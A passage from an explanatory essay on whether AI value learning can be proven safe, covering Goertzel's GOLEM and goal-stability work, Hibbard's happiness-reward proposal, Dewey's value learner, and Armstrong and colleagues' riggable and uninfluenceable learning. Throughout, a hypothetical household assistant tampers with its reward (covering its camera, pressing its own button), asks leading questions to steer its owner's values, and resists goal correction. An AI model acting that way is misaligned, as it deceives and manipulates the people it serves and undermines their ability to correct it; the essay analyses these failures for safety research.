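The last claim is easy to miss because people use the same name for a design and for the machine built from it. The proof assumes that the assistant's camera is always right, its button never sticks and it has unlimited time to calculate, but the machine in the living room has a lens that can crack and software that only approximates the calculations.

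### The form of a guarantee

A theorem that connected all six claims would say how good the learner's policy $\pi$ is by the intended values. Its general form is that, if assumptions $A_1, \ldots, A_k$ hold, then

$$\Pr\big(L(\pi) \leq \varepsilon\big) \geq 1-\delta$$

Here $L(\pi)$ is the loss, $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable loss, and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call a policy with such a guarantee "probably approximately aligned".

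The $\delta$ usually allows for bad luck in the data. For example, with $\beta = 2$, the owner who values order chooses the toy box over the sofa with probability 0.88. About 1.4% of the time, she will mistakenly choose the sofa at least three times out of five. If she chooses it exactly three times, the learner's belief in the order goal drops from one third to about 2%, even though its human model is correct. A theorem can allow for such runs of luck because the model gives their probability, but it can't allow for a wrong model in this way, so it has to assume that the model is correct.

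Theorists often measure loss as regret, the reward lost in comparison with the best policy in a stated class $\Pi$. Over $T$ steps in environment $\mu$, it is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected value when policy $\pi$ acts in $\mu$. The reward $r_t$ has to be the intended one. Suppose the owner leaves the room in a mess and goes away for a week, and the assistant has the button goal and does nothing. If each orderly evening counts as 1, its regret is 7. If each button press counts as 1, its regret is zero, because no policy open to it could have got the button pressed. The class $\Pi$ matters as well, since a dusty top shelf adds no regret if none of the policies in the class would have dusted it.

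An asymptotic result describes what happens as time goes on without limit, for instance that regret per step goes to zero:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{\mathrm{Reg}_T(\pi,\mu)}{T} = 0$$

An assistant that wrecks the living room every day for a century and keeps it tidy from then on would satisfy an asymptotic guarantee. A finite-sample result bounds the regret after any given number of evenings, $T$. If a theorem showed that regret is never more than $20\sqrt{T}$, for example, the assistant would lose at most 632 of the first 1,000 evenings, which is a weak guarantee. Over the first million evenings, it would lose at most 20,000, or one in fifty.

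Results also differ in which environments they cover. A worst-case bound holds for every environment in a class, while an average-case bound holds only for the average across them, weighted by a prior. If 999 households lose nothing and one loses 1,000 evenings, the average regret is one evening and the worst is 1,000. AIXI's optimality is average-case, so the owner can take reassurance from it only to the extent that AIXI's prior gives weight to households like hers.

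### When the assumptions are only probably true

Suppose someone is 95% sure of each of six assumptions. Each has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum, 30%. The chance that all six are true is therefore at least 70%, however they are related. If they are independent, it is $0.95^6$, or 73.5%. If they tend to be false together, it could be as high as 95%. Someone who wants a guaranteed 95% chance that all six are true has to be about 99.2% sure of each.

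The 70% is the probability that the theorem applies, not the probability of a good outcome. With $\delta$ at 0.05, the probability of an acceptable loss is at least 0.70 × 0.95, or 66.5%. If an assumption is false, the theorem doesn't apply, but the outcome may still be good. For example, a camera that is wrong once a month violates the assumption that it is always right, but may do no harm. If things went well in half of the remaining 30% of cases, the chance of a good outcome would be at least 81.5%. The true chance could also be lower than 66.5%, because someone may have been too confident about the six assumptions, overlooked a seventh or made a mistake in the proof.

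The anecdotes in Gwern's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* suggest that mistakes in proofs are common. Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly thought that most of the new results he saw were true but that perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's collected papers for their editors, and she could repair every theorem except one in a late paper. Gwern concludes that a theorem is usually true even when its proof is faulty. This is encouraging, but mathematicians may guess well because of long familiarity with their subject, and nobody has such familiarity with machines that learn values.

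### Attacks on provably secure encryption

Cryptographers have been proving theorems about intelligent opponents for decades, and MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) describes what happened to some of those theorems. In 1979, Michael Rabin published an encryption scheme that uses a number $n$, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message $m$, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after division by $n$. Decrypting means finding a square root of that remainder, which is easy for anyone who knows the primes. Rabin proved that anyone who can decrypt messages can also factor $n$. People believe that factoring is infeasible when $n$ is large, but nobody has proved it, so even a "provably secure" scheme depends on an assumption.

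The proof works roughly by choosing a number $x$, squaring it and having the result decrypted. The result generally has four square roots, so half the time the answer is a root $y$ other than $x$ or $n - x$. The difference between $x$ and $y$ then shares a factor with $n$. For example, with $n = 77$ and $x = 10$, the square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The four roots of 23 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the answer is 45, the difference is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77.

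Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker who tricks the user into decrypting a chosen square can follow the steps of Rabin's proof to learn the secret primes. Rabin's theorem was correct, but it covered only attackers who decrypt messages without the user's help.

The same could easily happen with a theorem about the assistant. Suppose a mathematician proves that camera images are reliable evidence of order, using a model in which the assistant can move toys, books and furniture. The theorem may be correct, but it doesn't apply to an assistant that can also hang a photograph in front of the lens. This problem is worse than in cryptography in one respect, because a more capable assistant will find actions that the mathematician didn't think to list.

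Other attacks used information that the proofs had left out. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of the RSA encryption system by studying the error messages it sent back after failed attempts. Attackers can also measure a computer's power consumption or the radiation it gives off. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. Boldyreva and colleagues published a "provably secure" digital signature system in 2007, but its four-page proof contained an undetected error, and two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the system was easy to break.

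Gwern quotes a story from the mathematician Richard Hamming that shows how little checking the mathematics may settle. A colleague asked Hamming to check a calculation of the probability that a test bomb would ignite the whole atmosphere. Hamming found that the arithmetic seemed correct, but he couldn't vouch for the formulas describing oxygen and nitrogen because no experiment had reached the energies involved. The colleague replied that he had wanted Hamming to check the arithmetic, not the physics.

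### Goertzel's design for an AI that keeps its goals

Ben Goertzel had tried to find a provable design several years before he wrote the Value Learning Thesis. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted a theorem showing that an AI will try to maximise a given goal function according to its beliefs, and that it will preserve this property whenever it modifies itself. Yudkowsky stressed that such a theorem would be about the AI's thinking and would not prove that the physical outcome is good. Of the six claims, it would establish pursuit.

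In March 2010, Goertzel's *"Chinese Parent Theorem"?* set out a design in which some parts stay fixed while the rest can change completely. A Goal Evaluator outside the system scores each possible future by how well it fulfils the goal. Inside the system, a Searcher looks for better programs, and a Predictor estimates what would happen if the system ran each one. A Tester checks candidate Predictors against a record of the past. A fixed Metaprogram installs whichever program has the best expected score, and it replaces the Searcher and the Predictor in the same way when it finds better ones. The goal includes keeping this arrangement in place. The title comes from a friend's joke that the system needed a traditional Chinese parent to keep reminding it of its goals.

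Goertzel conjectured that such a system would keep both its structure and its goal, provided the Goal Evaluator works properly and nobody tampers with the hardware. He started a proof, but other work interrupted him before he finished. A reader said the first thing to prove was that the system would not take over its own reward signal. Goertzel answered that it could do so only by changing the fixed structure or the Goal Evaluator, so a proof that these stay the same would be enough.

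That answer is right about interference with the Evaluator, but it doesn't help if the Evaluator scores the wrong thing. An Evaluator that judged order from camera images would give the top score to a future with a photograph of an orderly scene in front of the lens, and the system would preserve that goal. Goertzel saw much of this problem. He thought that preserving a formally defined goal was probably not that hard, and that the really hard part was building an Evaluator that stays true to the spirit of the goal as the world changes. If the Evaluator had the same design as the system it scores, it would need its own Evaluator, and the series would have to end with a person or a different kind of program.

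Goertzel developed the idea under the name GOLEM, for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014), the published version, gives what he called "an informal but careful argument" that the design may be able to keep its goals while becoming radically more intelligent.

### Goertzel and MIRI on whether to demand proof

By October 2010, readers were telling Goertzel that building AGI without a proof of its friendliness amounted to killing everyone. He replied in an essay that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies republished. It criticised what he called the "Scary Idea" of the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), which was that advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to cause an involuntary end to the human race.

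Goertzel doubted that provably safe AGI was feasible. He argued that a proof about a computer is a proof about a mathematical object, and that its relevance to a physical machine depends on laws of physics that scientists may revise. He also thought safety and friendliness were too vague to turn into an exact goal. Because people grasp human values largely through experience and empathy, he thought the best way to convey them to a machine was probably to interact with it, but he admitted that this process does not lend itself to guarantees. He thought GOLEM might be a path to provable safety, but that it would waste far too much computation to be practical, and he strongly suspected that any feasible system with high general intelligence would be unpredictable to some degree.

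Goertzel proposed building early systems, such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video-game characters, and studying their ethics as well as their intelligence. People could then use a theory drawn from these experiments to decide whether to go further or stop. His critics feared that an early system might rapidly improve itself beyond anyone's control. Goertzel thought this very unlikely before a system had plainly reached the level of a highly intelligent person.

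Unlike proofs, experiments can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in the assumptions. A month of testing in a real house might reveal the cracked lens. But experiments don't avoid the problem of transfer, since Goertzel's plan depends on early systems being a good guide to later, more powerful ones.

In a 2013 post, MIRI conceded much of what he had said about certainty. Nobody can be completely sure that a formal specification captures everything people care about, or that a long proof contains no error. MIRI also thought friendliness harder to specify than security, because it involves so much philosophy. It valued proofs as a complement to testing, because they give more confidence than engineers could otherwise have. It did not expect to verify an entire AGI, and suggested that a proof might cover only the top layer of control.

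The post quotes a 2005 remark by Yudkowsky that, if the underlying logic is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. An informal argument of ten thousand steps, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, would almost certainly contain a mistake. Yudkowsky had machine-checked proofs in mind, and for those the point is strong. But checking the steps between the assumptions and the conclusion does not make the assumptions more reliable.

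MIRI's slogan was "If we prove it correct, it might work", and it added that without a proof it definitely won't. The post gives good reasons for the first claim, but none of its cases from cryptography shows that an unproved system must fail. MIRI and Goertzel agreed that proofs depend on assumptions and that the goal is very hard to define, but they disagreed about how dangerous it is to go ahead without a proof. Some later claims for proof have been bolder than MIRI's. According to *Provably safe systems* (2023), such systems could counteract every risk in a survey that ranges from bioterrorism to rogue AI.

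Goertzel also demanded more rigour from the other side. In the 2010 essay, he wrote that he had not seen a clear logical argument for the Scary Idea, so he pieced one together from conversations. In his reconstruction, a mind picked at random would probably not care about people, human values are fragile, and a system might improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it. He found the premise about random minds reasonably plausible but irrelevant, because nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He and others wanted to give an AGI a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like design, then raise it with care.

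Goertzel repeated this criticism in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director. He asked the institute to either give up the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. He would have accepted careful analytic philosophy instead of a mathematical argument. Muehlhauser agreed that the view was common at the institute and that no one had published an argument for it that he found clear and formal enough. He planned to write up whatever he still believed after trying to formalise the arguments.

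One reader of the dialogue thought the argument was simple: rapid self-improvement will make an AI enormously powerful, its goals will then become fixed, the results will be horrible unless those goals are right in every respect, and an AI has little chance of arriving at human values by itself. As in a conditional proof, uncertainty about the premises limits confidence in the conclusion. Someone who is 90% sure of each of these four premises can conclude only that all four are true with probability at least 60%. That would justify a great deal of caution, but it is well short of "almost certain".

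Goertzel's charge therefore counts against confident predictions of disaster, but it doesn't make his own approach any safer. When Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, he repeated his objection to the leap from "might" to "almost certainly" in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, and conceded that his preferred designs guarantee nothing. The AI company Mechanize, which has an obvious interest in the matter, complained in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that its critics have "no standard argument to respond to", although it treated the book as the closest thing to one.

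Meanwhile, Goertzel had returned to the search for guarantees. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, looked for conditions under which a system that rewrites itself would at least probably keep its goals. He now rejected the fixed parts on which his 2010 design had relied, because an intelligent system could work around them or persuade someone to change them. He turned instead to the contraction mapping theorem. Let $F$ be the change that one round of self-modification makes to the system, and let $d$ measure the distance between two possible versions of it. If there is a number $c < 1$ such that

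$$d(F(x),F(y)) \leq c\,d(x,y)$$

for all versions $x$ and $y$, then repeated rounds bring the system ever closer to a single fixed point. With $c = 0.9$, the remaining distance is less than a tenth of the original after 22 rounds. Goertzel applied this to probability distributions over the system's states, asked only that the contraction hold on average, and sketched the proofs without giving them in full. The theorem shows that the system settles down, but whether it settles on the intended values is a separate question.

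Two years later, in *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel proposed combining theorems with measurements on running systems. He counts a system as possessing a goal if it recovers the goal after damage. To test this, engineers would copy the system into a sandbox, delete the goal's explicit statement, erase some of the memories that support it and time the recovery. He had not yet run these experiments. A reader objected that the measure registers any movement away from the current goal, so the system might undo a justified correction as if it were damage. If the household assistant possessed the camera goal in this sense, it might recover that goal each time the owner tried to replace it.

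## Learners that can influence what they are taught

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed rewarding machines for human happiness. He withdrew the proposal eleven years later, because such a machine could change the people whose happiness it was measuring. The household assistant can similarly affect what its owner sees, which questions she hears and perhaps, in time, what she wants.

### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objections

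In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected fixed laws for robots because they are ambiguous and take judgement to apply. He preferred to give machines emotions by wiring in a trained recogniser of human happiness, so that people's happiness rewards the machine and their unhappiness punishes it. He saw some of the dangers, including that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he took as his model a mother who values each of her children. He also wanted the machines to have no interests of their own.

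In a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky used this proposal as an example of technical failure. He argued that if the recogniser counted tiny smiley faces as smiling people, a superintelligence might fill the galaxy with them. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that the scenario contradicts itself, because it assumes an AI that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He added that even simple neural networks can learn the difference.

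Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that telling two images apart is trivial and that the hard part is deciding which of them counts as a smile. A black-and-white image with 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images and $2^{2^{65536}}$ ways of sorting them into smiles and everything else. The same problem arises with a three-pixel camera, which can produce eight images that can be sorted in 256 ways. If a teacher labels five of the eight, eight ways of sorting remain, one for each possible labelling of the other three. Which one the machine adopts depends on how it generalises.

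Yudkowsky thought people overlook this because they use their own values to classify things. Because Hibbard knew he didn't want a machine to make molecular smiley faces, he found it obvious that they are not smiles. Someone classifying artworks might find it just as obvious that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint.

This answers the charge of contradiction, because a machine can tell the two kinds of face apart and still find both rewarding. But it doesn't show that the machine would go wrong. Counting the possible categories shows that many bad ones fit the training data, though a learning method may strongly favour the good ones.

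Neural networks have since revived the dispute. Yudkowsky had ridiculed the idea of making a chess player by training a network on winning and losing games, but networks trained on chess records now play well. His critics add that a language model gives the sensible answer when asked about tiny molecular smiley faces. They conclude that counting categories was a poor way to predict what networks learn. His defenders reply that a model trained to produce highly rated answers would give the sensible answer whatever it was pursuing. The critics object that this assumes language models are trying to get high ratings, which they doubt. The critics have good evidence that networks can learn categories nobody knows how to define, but that evidence concerns what a system can describe, and Hibbard's machine would also have to pursue the right category.

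Yudkowsky had another objection, which applies even if the recogniser agrees with Hibbard about every possible smile. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles. In 2004 Hibbard had revised the plan so that people's expressions of agreement would reinforce the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the machine could then mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying yes.

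In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) withdrew the plan. By 2008 he had replaced happiness with "long-term life satisfaction", and he now accepted that the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He called this a special case of a general problem with reward learning, and credited Marcus Hutter's 2005 book and Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper with describing it. He did not accept that his machine would have filled the galaxy with smiling faces, and considered that argument moot, but his admission is close to Yudkowsky's point about permanent smiles. A more accurate recogniser would not prevent such modification, because the modified people really would be satisfied.

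### Dewey's value learner

In place of a reward, Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave his agent a pool of candidate utility functions. Let $P(h \mid \pi)$ be the learner's probability that policy $\pi$ leads to the complete history $h$, and let $P(U \mid h)$ be the probability that $U$ is the right utility function, given that history. The value of the policy is then

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

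The inner sum scores one possible future by every candidate utility function, giving more weight to the functions that this future would make more probable. The outer sum averages over the possible futures.

Suppose the owner is away for the evening and the assistant, whose arm is now long enough to reach the button, gives the order goal a probability of 0.9 and the button goal 0.1. Pressing the button earns a reward of 1 and tidying earns 0, so a reward maximiser presses the button itself. The value learner scores pressing the button at 0 for the order goal and 1 for the button goal, or 0.1 on average. Tidying scores 0.9 on average, so the value learner tidies. This assumes that $P(U \mid h)$ doesn't count a press by the assistant's own arm as evidence of what the owner wants.

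The formula judges each future by what the learner would believe at the end of it. The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* uses the example of a drone delivering a sandwich to explain that a value learner must do this to behave sensibly. The same is true of the assistant. Suppose guests are coming, and it thinks the owner is equally likely to want their coats in the hall or in the bedroom. Either place scores 0.5 by its present beliefs, whether or not it asks her first. Asking and then obeying scores 1 by the beliefs it would have after her answer. Using its later beliefs therefore gives the assistant a reason to ask, but may also give it a reason to steer those beliefs towards a goal that is easy to satisfy.

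According to the post, value learning doesn't permit wireheading (taking control of one's own reward signal) in the traditional sense, because the utility function changes through an abstract process rather than a physical one. The assistant can't alter $P(U \mid h)$, which is part of its definition. This is true of the formula, but the protection depends entirely on the choice of $P(U \mid h)$ and of the candidate utility functions, and the formula specifies neither. A designer could easily write a $P(U \mid h)$ that treats every button press as evidence, no matter who pressed the button. The assistant could then press it to convince itself that an easy goal was the right one.

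### Utility functions based on a model of the world

Dewey's candidate utility functions depend on the interaction history, so a learner that can falsify its own percepts may satisfy one without changing anything else in the world. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied this problem with an imaginary "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its observations with any others.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, summarises their argument for reward maximisers. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and $r$ the average reward it can earn honestly, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Not using it is worth at most $pr + (1-p)$. The agent will therefore use the box whenever

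$$p > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

A learner that earns 0.8 honestly will use the box once it is more than 83% sure the box exists, and it can become surer by exploring.

Hibbard proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent first finds the most probable model of its environment, $q_0$, given its history:

$$q_0 = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here $\rho(q)$ is a prior that favours shorter programs. The agent then scores what the model implies about the state of the world. If $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states, the utility is

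$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

Hibbard used his dogs to illustrate the idea. They were out of his sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged their happiness from that belief. Watching a film would change what he saw without changing what he believed about the dogs.

For the assistant, $z$ might record whether the room is orderly. If the assistant hangs a photograph in front of the lens, the image looks perfect, but the assistant's history also includes hanging the photograph. Under a good model, the probability that the room is orderly given that history might be only 5%, so the utility would be 0.05. The photograph would also make it harder to notice toys on the floor, so the assistant has a reason to leave the lens clear.

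The designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so Hibbard suggested writing specifications, such as verbal descriptions, images or a person's name and address, for the agent to match to structures in the model it learns. If it finds no match, it fails or keeps looking. He accepted that this could not work in every possible environment, though he thought it should work in the physical world. He also acknowledged that he had shown that the method prevents self-delusion in only two examples, and had not proved it for any broad class of agents.

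A specification may also match the wrong structure. Pictures of tidy rooms might match how a room looks from one corner rather than its tidiness, which is the same problem as the smiley faces. An agent that never deludes itself can still modify people, so the error Hibbard admitted in 2012 needs a separate remedy.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposed that people should judge outcomes from a different point in time. For example, if an owner judges next year's household by the values she holds today, her assistant gains nothing by drugging her into contentment, because today she would hate the idea. But she might also reject changes that she would later welcome, such as turning the living room into a workshop. Hibbard also discusses how hard it is to prove ethical properties of AI systems, and suggests estimating the probability of failure and making it as small as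 possible.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong pointed out in 2015 that learning values differs from learning facts because the learner already has values while it is learning new ones. Its existing values may make it unwilling to learn or give it a reason to manipulate the process. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defined two properties that a learning process should have to avoid this.

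They describe a learning process $\rho$ by the probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ that it gives each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$. As in Dewey's formula, the learner tries to score well on whichever function it ends up with. A process is unriggable if the learner's choice of policy makes no difference to the average reward function it expects to end up with. That is, after any partial history $h_m$, the sum

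$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\,R$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, where $\xi$ is the learner's prior over environments. A process that fails this test is riggable.

A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment, so that all the learner can do is find out which environment it is in. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment $\mu$, such that

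$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as his goal. Banking is easier, and earns 10 if it is his goal. Medicine earns 1. The type of learning process depends on what he believes about his parents:

| The child's belief | Learning process |
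|---|---|
| Both parents would give the same answer, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say banker or doctor, whatever the other would say | Unriggable but influenceable |
| His mother would say banker and his father doctor | Riggable |

If the parents agree, their shared opinion is a fact that the child can discover by asking either of them. If their answers are independent, the odds are even whichever parent he asks, so his choice of parent can't make banking more likely. But his choice may still determine the answer. If his mother would say banker and his father doctor, no earlier fact determines which career is right for him. If he knows in advance that they disagree in this way, he picks his career by picking which parent to ask.

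Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because nobody can expect evidence about a fixed fact to move their beliefs in a particular direction. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of environments, that makes the same predictions and has the same average reward function after every history, so the same behaviour is optimal under both.

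That theorem does not guarantee good behaviour, as another of their examples shows. An agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide whether it plays white or black. It normally scores by winning, but before the toss it can swap its goal so that it scores when its opponent wins. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. By the theorem, some uninfluenceable process would lead to the same behaviour. Its reward functions would include mixtures such as one and a half times one goal minus half the other, but the process would still satisfy the definition of uninfluenceable.

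Unriggability does prevent one kind of waste. Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy "sacrifices reward with certainty" if some other policy is sure to do better according to every reward function the process might select. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. They also prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions that preserves weighted averages would make the best policy do it. For example, the child knows that his mother will say banker and his father doctor. If asking his mother loses him one point whether his goal is to be a banker or a doctor, he still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 he would earn as a doctor. He therefore sacrifices reward with certainty.

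Armstrong and colleagues trained simple learners in versions of this story. The learner moves around a grid of twelve squares that contains some money, a stethoscope and the two parents, and every step lowers its score by 0.1. In one version, the learner could predict that its mother would say banker, but the money didn't count in full until it had walked over and heard her say so. It scored 9.5, but going straight to the money would have scored 9.9 by a banker's goal. In another version, both parents would have said doctor, and the learner avoided them. Its goal stayed an even mixture of the two careers until it asked a parent, so it took the money and scored 4.9 by that mixed goal, which was −0.1 by a doctor's goal.

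An uninfluenceable learning process can still select the wrong goal. If an assistant's learning process selects the button goal after every possible history, that process is uninfluenceable, because nothing the assistant does can change the conclusion, but the assistant will press the button itself as soon as it can reach the wall. A proof that the assistant learns the intended values must also show that the fact it discovers is the owner's wish.

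### A leading question

Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether the owner wants everything in its proper place or just a clear floor. It can clear the floor perfectly, for a score of 1.0. It scores only 0.6 at putting everything in its place, because it doesn't know where half the things belong. If it asks a neutral question, the two answers are equally likely, and its expected score is

$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 1.0 = 0.8$$

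It could also ask, "A clear floor is all you need, isn't it?" If she agrees 90% of the time and the assistant takes her at her word, its expected score is

$$0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 1.0 = 0.96$$

Even if the leading question carries a penalty of 0.1, perhaps because it irritates her, the assistant expects 0.86 from asking it and prefers it to the neutral question. The same holds for any penalty below 0.16.

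This process is riggable because the assistant predicts that its wording will affect her answer and then ignores the wording when it interprets the answer. A learner with a consistent human model would account for the wording both times. Say she agrees with the leading question 95% of the time if a clear floor is all she wants and 85% of the time if it isn't. Her agreement then raises the probability of the easy goal from 50% to about 53%, and her disagreement lowers it to 25%. She agrees 90% of the time overall, so the average is still 50%, and the assistant can't expect to shift its own conclusion by asking. Since even complete knowledge of her wishes is worth only 0.8, a leading question with a penalty of 0.1 is worth at most 0.7.

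Consistency removes the motive for manipulation, but it doesn't make the assistant's model of the human correct. An assistant that wrongly believes wording has no effect would expect even odds whichever question it asked. It would have no reason to prefer the leading question, but it might ask that question by accident and then trust the answer far too much.

The case is harder if the question changes what the owner wants. She may have had no firm view until the assistant suggested that a clear floor was enough, and may now sincerely believe it. Many models of value learning treat a person's values as a fact that exists before learning starts, which makes the process uninfluenceable by construction. That assumption is plausible for everyday wishes, such as wanting a say in what the robot does this evening, but less plausible for views about the distant future. People may form those views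 only through long reflection and discussion, and a capable assistant would probably take part in the discussion.

One reply is that such values are already implicit in how a person thinks, since otherwise she would have no reason to care how her reflection turned out. If so, there is a fact to learn, but the assistant would still have to know which influences on her reflection help bring out her values and which replace them.

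### Tampering with the reward process

The leading question is an example of what Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call reward tampering, meaning inappropriate influence by an agent on the process that produces its rewards. An agent may tamper with its reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number. For example, some versions of *Super Mario* contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, which a capable agent might use to set its own score. An agent may also tamper with the information the reward function receives, as the assistant does when it hangs a photograph in front of the lens. If people's feedback trains the reward function, an agent can also tamper with the function by influencing that feedback, which Everitt and colleagues call feedback tampering.

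Causal diagrams can help determine when an agent has a reason to tamper. In this analysis, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can do so and the event would increase the reward it observes. The diagram has an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. If no chain of arrows runs from the agent's actions through the event to its reward, bringing about the event can't be an instrumental goal. If there is such a chain, it might be one.

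Such a result is valuable for value learning because it holds however capable the agent becomes. But it depends on the diagram, just as Rabin's theorem depended on a list of what attackers could do. Someone who left out the arrow from the assistant's questions to the owner's answers would wrongly conclude that the assistant has no reason to ask leading questions. The analysis also concerns agents that choose actions to maximise reward, and it doesn't establish whether training produces such an agent.

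### Proposed remedies and their price

An agent that judged every possible future by its current reward function would gain nothing by installing one that is easier to satisfy, because the current function would score the result. Similarly, Hibbard proved under some usual assumptions that agents that can modify their utility functions will choose not to.

The drawback is that the agent may resist correction. An assistant with the camera goal expects fewer tidy images if its owner gives it the order goal, so the change is a loss when judged by its current goal. Everitt and colleagues note that preventing such an update is a form of reward tampering. An assistant that is unsure of its goal may have a reason to accept correction. This is the idea behind the off-switch game, a model of a machine that can let a person turn it off.

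Armstrong and colleagues found a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they illustrate with a reward function written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago can't affect what it is. An agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the reward function itself. But the agent could instead be told to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. It could still write a message, but it would learn nothing from doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

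In the general version, the designer chooses a default policy $\pi_0$. The right reward function is the one that the original process would have selected if the agent had followed that policy:

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\,P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

The assistant's default could be to ask the neutral question. It might still ask the leading one, but her answer would count only as evidence of what she would have said to the neutral question, so the assistant could no longer obtain the 0.96.

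Armstrong and colleagues tested this in their grid, with going to the mother as the default. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary learner asked the father, because he was closer. It predicted a score of 5.2, but scored only 2.45 by the mother's standard. The counterfactual learner walked further to ask the mother, and scored 5.0. This comparison favors the counterfactual learner because Armstrong and colleagues defined the correct goal as the one the mother gives. If the father's advice had been the better guide, the ordinary learner would have scored higher. The designer still has to choose the right teacher, even though the remedy prevents the learner from choosing its own.

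The designer also has to define terms such as "ask" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine to use, and the machine has to estimate what would have happened under a policy it didn't follow. The largest drawback is again that the process is hard to correct. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer has to settle a great deal rigorously in advance. If the owner finds after a month that the neutral question was badly worded, she can't replace it without giving the assistant a reason to influence the replacement.

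They also describe an algebraic remedy, which adds corrections to the reward functions until their average no longer depends on what the agent does. This makes the process unriggable but can create goals that nobody proposed. In one example, an action $a$ always selects the reward function $R$, while another action $a'$ leaves it to chance whether $R$ or $R'$ is selected. After the correction, $a'$ leads either to an even mixture of the two or to

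$$\tfrac{3}{2}R - \tfrac{1}{2}R'$$

If $R$ rewards a clear floor and $R'$ rewards having everything in its place, an assistant with this goal would clear the floor and then score extra by putting things where they don't belong.

Another approach, which researchers sometimes call decoupled feedback, is to ask people about hypothetical situations instead of the one the agent is in. The owner might rate descriptions of rooms the assistant has never entered, so it can't improve her ratings by hiding toys behind the sofa. But someone has to choose and write the descriptions, and if the assistant does that, it can slant them as easily as it can slant a question.

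Armstrong and colleagues left open whether some compromise could be "almost unriggable" and still easy to modify. Suppose careful design weakened the leading question in the example, so that asking it made the easy goal only 55% likely. The assistant would then expect 0.82 from asking it, 0.02 more than from the neutral question, and a small penalty for leading questions would deter the assistant. The penalty would stop working if the assistant found a more persuasive way of asking.

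## Why behaviour and feedback do not settle what a person values

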